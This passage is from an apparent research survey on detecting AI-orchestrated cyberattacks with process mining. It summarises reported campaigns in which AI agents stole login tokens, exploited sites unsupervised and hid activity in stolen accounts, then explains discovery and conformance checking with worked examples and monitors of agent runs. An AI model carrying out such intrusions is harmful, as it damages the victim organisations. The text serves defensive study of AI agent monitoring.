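GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations. AI workflows handled most of the operation, from preparing tools to removing data, and the human operator intervened mainly to adjust their instructions. But Anthropic writes that the AI ran commands on victims' systems and moved through their networks "under the actor's direction." Anthropic gives no overall duration or request rate for the campaign.

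In one operation, GTG-50014, a set of suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations' accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another operation, the group went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. The operators often set a general goal and let the AI examine the environment, write and run scripts, and repeat until it succeeded.

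GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, targeted about 50 organizations. A lead agent divided work among many others, and the group's data collection and vulnerability research continued while the operators were away, whereas GTG-1002 was active during office hours. People developed the system, used its output and took part in intrusions once there was access to exploit. This is the only one of these cases for which Anthropic describes the order of individual tool calls. In the vulnerability research, thousands of calls went to a software analysis program, and consecutive calls to that program dominated the sequence. This research preceded any attack on a live system, so it would not appear in a victim's logs.

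GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful approach with small changes. Anthropic describes one of the actor's workflows as human-directed and another as autonomous, in which agents tested and exploited websites without supervision.

Attackers also used stolen access keys to run their work on other customers' accounts. One activist campaign, GTG-50029, did this for a month, mixing its requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners. If a provider treated each account as a case, the trace would combine the attack with the owner's legitimate activity.

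Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of these cases, which partly answers the complaint about GTG-1002. The indicators help defenders find traces of the attackers, but they don't show the order of actions or when people intervened.

### A session with a person at every stage

*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) is the closest source for a human-driven comparison. It describes records from CAI, an open-source agent framework for security work developed by Alias Robotics. In one session, a person prompted each stage over about 1.5 hours. The session lasted longer than the whole Sysdig intrusion and fell within the one to four hours that GTG-1002's AI spent on a single exploitation sequence, so total duration doesn't separate the two kinds of attack.

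The number of human inputs might not distinguish AI-orchestrated attacks from human-driven ones either. A person directing a six-stage attack could prompt the AI once per stage, about as often as GTG-1002's operators intervened. The distinction depends on whether the person supplies the next goal or approves one the AI has proposed, and an analyst would have to read the messages to find out.

The full corpus contains 230,935 session logs and 26,027,742 user prompts, collected between March 2025 and May 2026 from 16,768 network addresses in 123 countries. The sessions range from authorized security tests and bank assessments to training exercises, and the logs include both failed and successful steps. Mayoral-Vilches writes that Alias Robotics designed the framework primarily to collect data. The company therefore has harness-side records.

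Sessions average about 113 user prompts, which suggests that people were often closely involved. But a few very long sessions could raise the average, and it doesn't show how many actions the AI took between prompts. Users wrote some prompts only to tell the AI to resume earlier work.

The labels won't resolve this. A heuristic, meaning a set of approximate rules, classified individual prompts rather than whole sessions:

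| Label | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Offensive | 36.4% |
| Business or integration | 27.5% |
| Attacker intent | 20.1% |
| Defensive | 4.4% |

The offensive and attacker-intent categories overlap by design. All four categories describe a prompt's subject or apparent purpose, so a researcher comparing human-driven with AI-orchestrated sessions would have to relabel the sessions.

Only partner organizations and selected customers have access. Users often pasted working credentials and the names of live systems into their prompts, so an unrestricted release would expose this information.

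### Which signs recur

The table compares the cases. Where an account gives no figure, the entry reads "not stated."

| Case | Observer and log | Duration | Pace | Human role | Evidence released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Model provider; provider-side | Stretches of 1–6 hours in the examples | Several requests per second at peak | 4–6 decisions per campaign | Written account; indicators shared privately |
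| Sysdig intrusion | Security company; target-side | 69 minutes | Eight sessions in 113 seconds | Unknown | Timeline, selected commands, addresses |
| Hugging Face breach | Victim and model developer; both sides | Five days | Up to 7,677 actions per day | Set the tests; did not direct the attack | Redacted replay and written reports |
| GTG-20006 | Model provider; provider-side | Not stated | Not stated | Adjusted workflows; directed parts of intrusions | Written account and indicators |
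| GTG-50014 | Model provider; provider-side | About 3 and 34 hours in two operations | Over 2,100 token sets in 34 hours | Often set general goals | Written account and indicators |
| GTG-10007 | Model provider; provider-side | Not stated | Thousands of calls in software analysis | Built the system; joined intrusions | Written account |
| GTG-50020 | Model provider; provider-side | Four days for one campaign | About 30 companies in that time | Directed one workflow; another ran unsupervised | Written account and addresses |
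| CAI session | Framework developer; harness-side | About 1.5 hours | Not stated | Prompted each stage | Corpus open only to partners and customers |

Parallel activity is the most widely reported feature of these campaigns. Anthropic, Sysdig and the investigators of the Hugging Face breach all describe it, although scripts can also run in parallel. All three also describe later steps that used the results of earlier ones, but human attackers work this way too.

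Most of the provider-side accounts describe long stretches of AI work with little human input. For deliberate attacks, that evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, but the Hugging Face breach independently shows that agents can sustain an intrusion without direction. The sustained rate of several requests per second and the figure of four to six human decisions both come from Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. Only Clark reports the stray planning note and the commands formatted for a machine reader.

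Observers singled out these attacks partly because they looked automated or unusually autonomous, so a slow agent that paused often could have been missed. None of the accounts includes comparable measurements of human-driven attacks on the same targets. The recurring signs are worth testing, but their error rates are unknown.

No complete, timestamped log of a real AI-orchestrated campaign appears to be public. Hugging Face's replay comes closest, but it shows representative commands with identifying details removed or made generic, and the agents were taking a test. For GTG-1002, only a sequence of phases and a peak rate are public, which is too little to reconstruct a single trace.

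## How does process discovery turn an action log into a model of behaviour?

Process discovery builds a model from an event log, without any prior description of how the process should run. A discovery algorithm takes a set of traces and produces a diagram that allows some sequences of activities and excludes others. Investigators divided GTG-1002 and the Hugging Face breach into phases after reading the records, whereas an algorithm would derive the order of steps by counting which actions followed which.

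Van der Aalst points out in *Discovering Directly-Follows Complete Petri Nets From Event Data* that event data provide only positive examples. A log records which sequences happened, but not which ones are impossible. The algorithm therefore has to guess which unseen sequences the process would also allow, and the main algorithms do this in different ways.

### The directly-follows graph

Suppose a coding agent fixes ten small bugs. It can read a file, edit it, run the tests and commit the change, which means saving it to the project's history. The invented log contains three different traces:

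| Trace | Runs |
|---|---|
| ⟨read, edit, test, commit⟩ | 6 |
| ⟨read, edit, test, edit, test, commit⟩ | 3 |
| ⟨read, test, edit, commit⟩ | 1 |

In the three longer runs, the first fix presumably failed its test and the agent tried again. In the last run, the agent tested before editing and then committed a change it had not tested.

A directly-follows graph has one node for each activity. An arrow leads from one activity to another if the second ever comes immediately after the first in the same case, and the arrow carries the number of times this happened. Edit leads directly to test once in each of the six short runs, twice in each of the three longer ones and never in the last, which gives 6 + 3 × 2 = 12. The other counts come from the same procedure:

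| From | To | Calculation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | edit | 6 + 3 | 9 |
| edit | test | 6 + 3 × 2 | 12 |
| test | edit | 3 + 1 | 4 |
| test | commit | 6 + 3 | 9 |
| read | test | 1 | 1 |
| edit | commit | 1 | 1 |

The graph also marks where cases begin and end. Here all ten begin with read and end with commit.

Counting is fast even for very large logs, and the same log always gives the same graph. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose the method partly because it is deterministic. They tested customer service agents that they could reach only through a chat window. A language model first grouped replies with the same purpose under one activity name, and the graph then showed which activity followed which. For an airline booking agent, the graph had 46 activities and 54 transitions. They used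 it to find points where the agent should make a check, such as asking for confirmation before cancelling a flight, and wrote tests that tried to get past the check.

The main weakness of a directly-follows graph is that it records only which action comes immediately after which. In the coding example, the arrows allow a run to go from read to edit to commit without a test, although every run in the log included one. If the counts are converted to probabilities, nine in ten reads lead to an edit and one in 13 edits leads to a commit, so about 7 percent of simulated runs would take this route. The arrows between edit and test also allow a run to alternate between those two actions forever.

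Analysts often simplify a graph by deleting its rarest arrows. Deleting the two arrows with a count of 1 leaves a model in which the agent reads, repeats edit and test as often as necessary, and commits. This removes the false route that has no test, but it also hides the one run in which the agent committed an untested change. Process miners call such rare behavior noise, but in a security log it may be what an investigator is looking for.

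### The alpha algorithm and Petri nets

When edit sometimes follows test and test sometimes follows edit, the two activities may form a loop, or they may be independent tasks that can happen in either order. The alpha algorithm, which van der Aalst and two colleagues published in 2004, applies a simple rule to each pair of activities. If the first sometimes comes directly before the second but never directly after it, the algorithm puts them in that order. If both orders occur, it treats them as parallel. If neither occurs, it assumes no direct link between them.

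The result is a Petri net, a diagram of activities connected by places, which can hold tokens. An activity can happen only when every place leading into it holds a token. It then removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place it leads to. An activity that leads to two places therefore starts two parallel branches, and an activity with two incoming places must wait for both branches to finish.

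In the coding log, read comes before both edit and test, and both come before commit. Edit and test occur in both orders, so the alpha algorithm makes them parallel branches. The resulting net allows only ⟨read, edit, test, commit⟩ and ⟨read, test, edit, commit⟩. It reproduces seven of the ten runs but excludes the three in which the agent tried again, because the algorithm treats a loop as independent tasks. Deleting the unusual run wouldn't fix this, because the algorithm would then produce a net with no condition on when a test can happen.

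The alpha algorithm is guaranteed to recover the original model exactly for a large class of processes without such short loops, provided the log contains no noise and includes every possible direct succession at least once. Van der Aalst's newer variants also assume that the log is complete in this sense. Logs of AI agents will often be incomplete, because an agent with dozens of tools can follow almost any call with almost any other.

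### The heuristics miner

The heuristics miner uses the size of the counts, so that one odd run does not outweigh many ordinary ones. For two different activities a and b, it calculates a dependency value:

dependency of b on a = (times b directly follows a − times a directly follows b) ÷ (times b directly follows a + times a directly follows b + 1)

Edit directly follows read nine times and read never directly follows edit, so the value is (9 − 0) ÷ (9 + 0 + 1) = 0.9. The 1 in the denominator makes the value depend on the amount of evidence. If the reverse never occurs, a succession seen once scores 0.5 and one seen 99 times scores 0.99.

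| Relation | Forward | Reverse | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| read → edit | 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| test → commit | 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| read → test | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| edit → commit | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| edit → test | 12 | 4 | 0.47 |

Edit to test is the most common succession in the log, but it has the lowest value in the table. The formula counts each return from test to edit as evidence against a fixed order, although three of the four returns came from a loop. The heuristics miner therefore handles loops of two activities separately. It counts the patterns edit–test–edit and test–edit–test, which each occur three times, and calculates (3 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3 + 1) = 0.86. An activity that immediately repeats also needs its own formula, because its forward and reverse counts are equal and would cancel out.

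If the analyst then sets a threshold of 0.8, the miner keeps the steps from read to edit and from test to commit, and the loop between edit and test. It drops the two successions that occurred only once. The resulting model reproduces nine of the ten runs. But the heuristics miner can produce a model with dead ends, and a different threshold can give a different model of the same log.

### The inductive miner

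The inductive miner starts from the directly-follows graph and looks for a way to cut it into parts that follow one another, exclude one another, run in parallel or form a loop. It splits the log in the same way, repeats the search within each part, and stops when it reaches single activities. Because it builds the model only from blocks that fit together properly, every run of the model can finish. The basic version also guarantees that the model can reproduce every trace in the log.

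For the ten coding runs, the first cut puts read first, edit and test together in the middle, and commit last. Within the middle group, edit and test can each follow the other, and each sometimes comes first and sometimes last. The algorithm therefore makes them parallel and lets each repeat. The resulting model reproduces all ten runs, but it no longer links each edit to a test. It would allow the agent to edit five times and test once, in any order.

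The run that tested before editing causes this. A widely used variant of the inductive miner filters out infrequent successions before it cuts the graph. With that run's rare successions removed, the miner can represent the middle part as a single repeatable block in which edit is followed by test.

| Method | Runs reproduced | An unseen run that the model allows |
|---|---|---|
| Directly-follows graph, unfiltered | 10 of 10 | ⟨read, edit, commit⟩ |
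| Alpha algorithm | 7 of 10 | None |
| Heuristics miner, threshold 0.8 | 9 of 10 | ⟨read, edit, test, edit, test, edit, test, commit⟩ |
| Inductive miner, unfiltered | 10 of 10 | ⟨read, test, test, edit, commit⟩ |

A model of an attack therefore partly reflects the algorithm and its settings. Two models produced with different algorithms or noise filters may differ even if the attackers behaved the same way.

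### Discovery on the logs of AI agents

In *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025), Fournier, Limonad and David of IBM ran a small calculator application 290 times on the same expression, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. Three AI agents shared the work. One broke expressions into steps, one calculated with arithmetic tools, and a manager was supposed to delegate tasks to the other two. The researchers treated each run as a case and each tool call as an event. They named each activity after both the agent and the tool, so an addition by the calculator and an addition by the manager counted as different activities.

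Fournier and colleagues examined the log with the heuristics miner and with a causal method, which infers dependencies between calls from their timing. The heuristics miner's graph included a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the original sum had none. The logs showed that the language model had added parentheses around parts of the sum. The causal graph showed that the manager did arithmetic directly in most of the runs, although its developers had not explicitly given it any math tools. Giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools did not fully stop this, but stricter wording in its instructions did.

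The graph could show the manager's arithmetic only because the log already recorded which agent made each call. If the activity names had included only the tool, the manager's additions and the calculator's would have merged into one node. A target-side log merges the commands of people and AI agents in the same way.

Fournier and colleagues also calculated how many runs such a model needs. At one branching point, either the calculator or the manager performed the addition after a division. The 122 runs that reached this point gave the share of each branch to within 5.66 percentage points, and 157 runs would have narrowed the margin to 5. A rare branch needs more runs. If 1 percent of runs take it, a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires about 300 runs through that point (0.99ⁿ < 0.05, where n is the number of runs), but someone investigating an intrusion often has only one.

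The study covers one toy application, one sum and one language model, and does not compare the agents with people doing the same work. Members of the same group have since put the approach to practical use. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) mined a workflow graph from an agent's past runs as the first step in correcting its instructions. The corrections raised the agent's accuracy on a set of research tasks by 5.2 percentage points.

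*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study and covers coding agents. The researchers gave 500 real bug reports and other issues from open-source projects to two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each paired with four models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral Small and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 4,000 runs, 27 left empty records, according to *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026), so 3,973 remained.

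Liu and colleagues built a separate graph, which they call a Graphectory, for each run. Each distinct action is a node, and an agent that repeats an action returns to the same node. Arrows show the order of actions, and other links connect an action on a folder to an action on a file inside it. The graph can therefore show an agent opening the wrong folder, going back and trying the one next to it.

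They also labeled each action by its purpose: finding the bug, changing the code or checking the change. The same command can have different purposes. Running the tests before any edit usually helps find the bug, while running them afterwards checks the fix. In the ten-run log above, the activity name "test" covers both uses, so none of the four algorithms can separate them.

SWE-agent fixed the same Django bug with two different models, and the runs differed a lot even though the harness was the same. With Devstral, it took five steps to find the bug and five to change the code, then returned to each activity once before checking the result. With DeepSeek-V3, it took six steps to find the bug, changed the code once and submitted the fix without running any tests.

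Jyu and colleagues give the average number of nodes per graph for each combination:

| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.6 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.0 | 26.0 |
| Devstral Small | 23.5 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.5 | 59.9 |

Every model produced larger graphs in OpenHands than in SWE-agent, which Liu and colleagues attribute to OpenHands's more detailed instructions. Devstral's graphs were three times as large there, probably because its developers had trained it with that harness. Claude had the largest graphs in SWE-agent but not in OpenHands. Attackers often build their own harnesses, and an analyst who didn't know which harness was used could easily mistake its effect for the model's.

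Successful runs almost always ended with a check of the change, while failed ones often ended during the search for the bug or partway through a repair. Failed runs also looped more, and in one the agent tried to edit the same file 183 times. For most combinations, the size and looping of the graphs differed significantly between successful and failed runs. Claude was the exception, because it explored widely and tested repeatedly even when it succeeded. Harder tasks generally led to larger graphs.

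Liu and colleagues then built a monitor that updates the graph during a run and warns the agent when it loops or skips a phase. They tested it on 86 runs whose problems had recurred when the task was repeated. The share of solved tasks rose by 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points, depending on the model. This may overstate the monitor's benefit, because without the monitor, a task counted as solved only if all the repeated problem runs had solved it.

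These results, which are averages over hundreds of runs, show that the order of an agent's actions varies with the harness, the model, the difficulty of the task and whether the agent succeeds. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the graph of a single run is enough to identify the model that produced it, and they had no traces of human programmers fixing the same bugs.

### Discovery on attack logs

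In 2005, van der Aalst and de Medeiros proposed using the alpha algorithm on security records to learn normal behavior and spot departures from it. Macak and colleagues published a systematic review in 2022. According to Rodríguez, Betarte and Calegari (2024), in *A process mining-based method for attacker profiling using the MITRE ATT&CK taxonomy*, the review collected existing uses of process mining in computer security and concluded that a process-oriented approach would help detect and prevent attacks. The review appeared three years before Anthropic reported GTG-1002, so it could not have compared such campaigns with human-driven ones.

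Rodríguez and colleagues come closest to comparing kinds of attacker. For human attackers, they used the public PWNJUTSU dataset, in which 22 professional hackers each attacked an identical set of vulnerable machines. They ran the Windows machine's records through a tool that flags suspicious events and labels them with ATT&CK tactics. They then treated each hacker as a case and each tactic as an activity.

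One case, the hacker known as Team 12, was held out for testing. The other 21 cases contained 7,265 labeled events, 80 percent of which belonged to three tactics (execution, defense evasion and persistence). The inductive miner, with a filter to remove infrequent behavior, produced a model in which the attacker starts by either preparing resources, running code, or beginning a group of parallel activities that includes exploring the system and avoiding detection. Many of the activities can repeat.

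Rodríguez and colleagues then compared this model with Team 12's 70 events. Fitness, which measures how well a model can reproduce a trace, was 95 percent. Precision was 40 percent, which means the model allowed much more behaviour than Team 12 showed. This is a different measure from the precision that Balassone and colleagues reported. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that an analyst with only the model and this log could call the activity on the machine "at least suspicious."

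Rodríguez and colleagues did not make the comparison needed to support that conclusion. A model with many choices and loops can reproduce many kinds of behavior, perhaps including an administrator's ordinary work. The labeling tool had also removed every event that didn't look suspicious, which means that much of the detection happened before discovery began. They plan to estimate the false-positive rate with data from systems that are not under attack.

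To study automated attackers, the researchers ran the WannaCry ransomware five times on an isolated Windows machine. The inductive miner found seven tactics, including six of the eight that MITRE lists for WannaCry. But the labeling rules did not flag the creation of encrypted files, which is the main thing ransomware does, so that step was missing from the miner's input and no discovery algorithm could have recovered it.

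They compare the two kinds of attacker only in words. They write that human attacks stretch over minutes, hours or days and vary more from one attacker to the next, while automated actions can be milliseconds apart. Such speed can make a discovery algorithm produce a wrong model. In an excerpt from the WannaCry log, two events have the same timestamp to the millisecond, so their order is unknown. If the order of such a pair varies within a log, the alpha algorithm and the inductive miner will tend to model the two steps as parallel.

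The difference in variety is harder to interpret because the human data come from 21 people attacking one version of Windows, while the automated data come from five runs of one program on another version. Twenty-one people would probably vary more than a single program. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks may not be directly related, and neither dataset includes an AI agent.

Even a scripted attack can leave a varied log. In *DT-Leak*, Cordeiro, Silva and colleagues had an automated program imitate the data-stealing malware Agent Tesla on a Windows 11 machine. The program ran 30 cycles of 20 minutes each, collecting files and sending them out in small pieces at irregular intervals. The log contained 38,182 events in 1,541 cases, with 251 different traces. Each cycle produced about 51 cases, so a typical case covered much less than a whole attack. Some of the variety may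 come from how the researchers divided the log or from other activity on the machine. Still, many different traces don't by themselves point to a person or an AI agent.

Cordeiro and colleagues applied three discovery algorithms to the same log:

| Algorithm | Fitness | Precision | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive miner | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.670 |
| Heuristics miner | 0.999 | 0.564 | 0.684 |
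| Alpha algorithm | 0.078 | 0.649 | 0.237 |

The combined score also includes how simple the model is and how well it generalizes. The alpha algorithm failed almost completely on this noisy, repetitive log. The other two did about equally well, and the heuristics miner's lead of 0.014 on one log is too small to show which of them suits attack data better.

These scores measure how well each model represents the log and are not detection rates. Every attack in the experiment came from the same program, and Cordeiro and colleagues report no tests on ordinary computer use, human attackers or AI agents. They suggest that the time between activities can separate manual from automated work, but they had no data from manual attacks to test this.

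Hacking competitions are another source of attack logs. *Unveiling Attack Patterns from CTF Network Logs with Process Mining Techniques* describes a method that turns network traffic from these competitions into a directly-follows graph of the attacker's behavior, even though the organizers hide where the traffic comes from. The graph is meant to help defenders respond quickly, which they can do without knowing whether a person or a program is attacking.

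### The same model can have different authors

A discovered model describes behavior but does not identify who produced it. If a programmer had fixed the ten bugs by hand, taking the same actions in the same order, their log would give the same graphs, Petri nets and dependency values as the agent's. The programmer would probably have taken longer, but the models would not show the difference because all four algorithms use timestamps only to order events.

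A difference between two models may come from the operator, but it may equally come from the harness, the difficulty of the task, the attacked system, how the analyst labeled the events or the choice of algorithm. To isolate the operator's effect, researchers would need traces from people, scripts and AI agents that attempted the same tasks on the same systems, with the same logging. None of these studies has such data. Researchers would also need to measure how closely a new trace matches each group's model, which conformance checking does.

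## How does conformance checking measure departure from expected behaviour?

Conformance checking calculates how far a trace differs from a model. The model can come from a discovery algorithm, a written procedure or a list of rules. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) divides the main techniques into token replay, alignments and rule checking.

The coding log can illustrate all three. In the model that the heuristics miner produced from this log, the agent reads a file, edits it, runs the tests, repeats the edit and test if necessary, and commits the change. One of the ten runs, ⟨read, test, edit, commit⟩, doesn't fit this model.

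### Token replay

Token replay runs a trace through a Petri net one event at a time and counts the mismatches between them. The net for the coding model has five places: start, ready to edit, ready to test, tested, and finished. Each activity moves a token from one place to the next. A silent step, which leaves no event in the log, can return the token from "tested" to "ready to edit" so the agent can try again.

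If an activity needs a token that isn't there, the replay adds one, records it as missing and carries on:

| Event | Token needed in | Present? | New token goes to | Tokens in the net afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | start | Yes | ready to edit | ready to edit |
| test | ready to test | No, so the replay adds one | tested | ready to edit; tested |
| edit | ready to edit | Yes | ready to test | ready to test; tested |
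| commit | tested | Yes | finished | ready to test; finished |

At the end, the replay removes the token from "finished" and records the token still in "ready to test" as remaining. The missing token shows that the agent tested before it had edited anything, and the remaining token shows that it never tested its edit.

Fitness summarizes these counts in a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model can reproduce the trace perfectly. Berti and van der Aalst (2020), in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, give this formula:

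fitness = ½ × (1 − missing ÷ consumed) + ½ × (1 − remaining ÷ produced)

The replay produced five tokens, one at the start and one for each activity. It also consumed five, one for each activity and one from "finished" at the end. With one token missing and one remaining, fitness is ½ × (1 − 1/5) + ½ × (1 − 1/5) = 0.8.

The replay did not flag the commit, although the agent had not tested its edit, because the early test had left a token in "tested" and the commit used it. Berti and van der Aalst describe a larger version of this problem, called token flooding. When a trace differs greatly from the model, the tokens added during replay pile up and make further wrong steps look permitted, so the worst traces can score too high. They propose ways to remove the surplus tokens. An intrusion could easily differ enough from a model of ordinary work to cause token flooding.

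### Alignments

An alignment pairs the trace with the closest run of the model. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes alignments as the state of the art in conformance checking. Steps where the trace and the model agree carry no penalty. An event that appears only in the trace, or an activity that appears only in the model, usually adds a penalty of 1. The algorithm looks for the pairing with the lowest total penalty.

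| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | read | – | test | edit | commit |
| Model | read | edit | test | – | commit |

This alignment needs two corrections, an edit that the trace lacks and another that the model doesn't expect, so it costs 2. To turn the cost into a fitness score, the analyst divides it by the cost of the worst case, in which nothing matches. The worst case here has four unmatched events in the trace and four unmatched activities in the shortest run of the model:

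fitness = 1 − 2 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.75

Two other alignments also score 2. In one, the early test is an extra step and the test after the edit is missing. In the other, the agent went around the loop twice but skipped the first edit and the last test. The three alignments describe different mistakes, so an analyst who sees only one could assume it is the only explanation.

The average fitness of the ten coding runs is 0.975, because the other nine score 1. An average over a whole log can hide the one run that a security team would want to see. Alignments take much more computing power than token replay, especially for long traces and complex models. That could matter for agent logs, since the Hugging Face intrusion would be a single trace of 17,613 events if an analyst treated it as one case.

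### Precision

A model can achieve perfect fitness by allowing everything, so analysts also measure precision, which falls as the model allows more behavior that never occurred. A common method looks at each point in the observed runs and compares the next activities that the log contains with those that the model allows:

precision = next activities seen ÷ next activities allowed

Both numbers are totals over every step of every run. For the nine coding runs that fit, they are 51 and 54, which gives a precision of 0.94. The difference of 3 comes from the three longer runs, where the model allowed another edit after the second test but the agent always committed.

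A model that allowed any of the four activities at any time would have a fitness of 1 for every possible sequence of them, but its precision on the same nine runs would be about 0.3 at most. *Concurrency-Aware Process Model Forecasting with Causal Nets* (2026) notes that precision based on token replay covers only the parts of a log that fit the model, which is why the calculation here omits the tenth run. The paper therefore recommends interpreting precision together with fitness.

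### Checking rules instead of a complete flow

A flow model describes the whole route from start to finish. Declare, a language that Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst introduced in 2007, instead lists rules that a trace must satisfy and permits everything else. Two rules for the coding agent could be:

1. After every edit, there must be a test at some later point.
2. Before every commit, there must be a test at some earlier point.

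The run ⟨read, test, edit, commit⟩ breaks the first rule but satisfies the second, because a test comes before the commit. Rehse and colleagues describe a simple fitness score that compares the number of violations with the number of rules. The run violates one of the two rules, so it scores 0.5. The same run scores 0.8 with token replay and 0.75 with an alignment, so fitness scores are comparable only if they come from the same method and the same model.

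Rules work well when many routes are acceptable. An agent that makes three edits in a row, tests once and commits satisfies both rules, but has an alignment cost of 2 and a fitness of 0.8 against the flow model. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (Bala, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) recommends rules for flexible, knowledge-intensive work in which a strict sequence is hard to define or maintain. A complete flow model is more useful when the order of most steps matters, as in a payment procedure.

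However, a short list of rules leaves a lot of behaviour unchecked. An agent that only reads files satisfies both coding rules, since it never edits or commits anything. A violation of the first rule also can't be confirmed until the run ends, because the agent might still run a test.

### Adding delays to the model

Token replay, alignments and the two coding rules use timestamps only to put events in order. Stertz, Mangler and Rinderle-Ma (2020), in *Temporal Conformance Checking at Runtime based on Time-infused Process Models*, add a temporal profile, which holds the mean and standard deviation of each delay in past runs. It covers both the duration of a task and the gap between the end of one task and the start of the next. A new delay gets a z-score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

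z = |observed delay − mean| ÷ standard deviation

If the z-score exceeds a threshold, often 3, the method flags the delay and adds a penalty to the alignment cost. Suppose the gap between an edit and a test has a mean of 30 seconds and a standard deviation of 10. A gap of 70 seconds has a z-score of (70 − 30) ÷ 10 = 4, so the method flags it.

With the same profile, no gap can be flagged as too short, because even a delay of zero gives a z-score of 3, which doesn't exceed the threshold. In general, a threshold of 3 can't flag a step as too fast if the standard deviation is a third of the mean or more. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to notice a machine working faster than a person.

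Stertz and colleagues' data contain examples of both situations. They first used a public log of a financial process with 262,200 events in 13,087 cases. They built the profile from the earliest 80 percent of the cases and tested it on the rest. For all six tasks with recorded durations, the standard deviation was larger than the mean, so the method could flag a task only for taking too long. It flagged 43 of 12,650 durations and 259 of 12,654 gaps. One was a fraud check that began at 9:00 on a Thursday and ended at 6:15 the next morning. They had no expert on this process and could not tell which deviations mattered.

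The second log came from a factory where a robot moved and measured metal parts. One of its movements took 12.47 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.56 seconds, so a threshold of 3 standard deviations would catch anything faster than about 10.8 seconds. The method flagged 27 of 1,373 durations and 47 of 1,334 gaps. An expert traced some of the deviations to safety stops when people walked too close to the robot, and to one point when the raw material ran out, which made a part lighter and slightly changed the timing.

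An analyst can separate the duration of a task from the wait before it only if the log records a start and an end time for each event. Many logs, including the bug-fix log in the first section, have only one timestamp per event.

### Conformance checking on security logs

*Process Mining and Security*, by van der Aalst and de Medeiros, illustrates its 2005 proposal for security records with an invented web shop. The alpha algorithm built a Petri net from four acceptable sessions, and token replay checked two new sessions against it. Replay accepted the first, although its sequence was not among the original four. In the second, the customer placed an order without giving a password, and two tokens got stuck in front of the skipped step.

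Van der Aalst and de Medeiros also showed how to check only the security-critical part of a process, such as whether the password step comes before the order. They acknowledged that the discovered net does not limit how often a loop can repeat. If the loop were a login attempt, the net would accept endless password guessing unless an analyst added a limit. They did not test the idea on real attacks.

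Conformance checking failed to distinguish attacks from normal connections in a test on real network traffic. Zhong and Lisitsa (2022), in *Can process mining help in anomaly-based intrusion detection?*, used a public dataset of normal traffic and attacks. They treated each connection as a case and each packet as an event, named after the packet's control flags and whether the client or the server sent it. They mined a model from 20,000 normal connections with the inductive miner and then checked other traffic against it. Fitness was 1 for a separate set of normal connections and for all nine sets of attack traffic.

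There were two reasons for this. The model was very permissive and even allowed a connection to transmit data without the usual opening exchange. The attacks also mostly obeyed the connection rules, because they exploited the programs at either end. A tighter model would have fixed only the first problem. An agent that uses ordinary administrative commands could pass the conformance check in the same way if the event names record only which program it ran.

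Zhong and Lisitsa cite a more successful study by Myers and colleagues, who checked logs from industrial control systems and treated any case with a fitness below 1 as an anomaly. The average F-score over two datasets was 0.81 out of 1. The F-score combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. Industrial equipment repeats a limited set of routines, so its normal behavior is probably easier to model than that of a network or an office computer.

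Researchers have taken particular interest in insider threats because insiders have legitimate access, so defenders have to judge what they do with it. In *Towards Process Mining Utilization in Insider Threat Detection from Audit Logs*, Macák and colleagues discussed detecting these threats by visually inspecting process diagrams, checking conformance with a flow model, and checking rules. *An Insider Threat Detection Method Based on Business Process Mining* reports that its system effectively found anomalies in both employees' behavior and business activities. But the test used five synthetic business cases, and artificial data can make normal and abnormal behavior easier to separate than in practice.

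*Process-Aware Insider Threat Detection Using Windows Event Logs* (Mandilaras, 2025) uses records from three workstations in a small company, each used by one employee. The method looks for rare sequences, activity outside working hours, and immediate repetitions of the same action. Repetition can reveal automated password guessing, but it doesn't show whether a script or an AI agent is doing the guessing. With only three employees, one person's unusual but legitimate habit could look like an anomaly.

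In *Anomaly Detection Algorithms in Business Process Logs* (2008), Bezerra and Wainer objected to treating rare behavior as suspicious. They also pointed out that in fields such as medicine and software development, there may be no log that is known to be normal. They instead counted the nodes a discovery algorithm must add to a model to fit each trace, and classed a rare trace as an anomaly if it required more than two. In 150 logs with no anomalies, the average was 1.3 new nodes, but some traces required as many as seven, so this threshold would still cause false alarms.

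*Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses Declare rules to try to avoid flagging rare but legitimate behavior as anomalous. The method selects rules that seldom apply but almost always hold when they do. A person who knows the process then chooses the relevant ones, so the results still depend on that person knowing which exceptions are legitimate.

### Checking AI agents against rules

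Several recent projects check whether AI agents follow a required procedure. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) introduces a rule language based on the same kind of logic as Declare. Its rules can also refer to the inputs and results of tool calls. Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is the weighted share of rules it satisfies.

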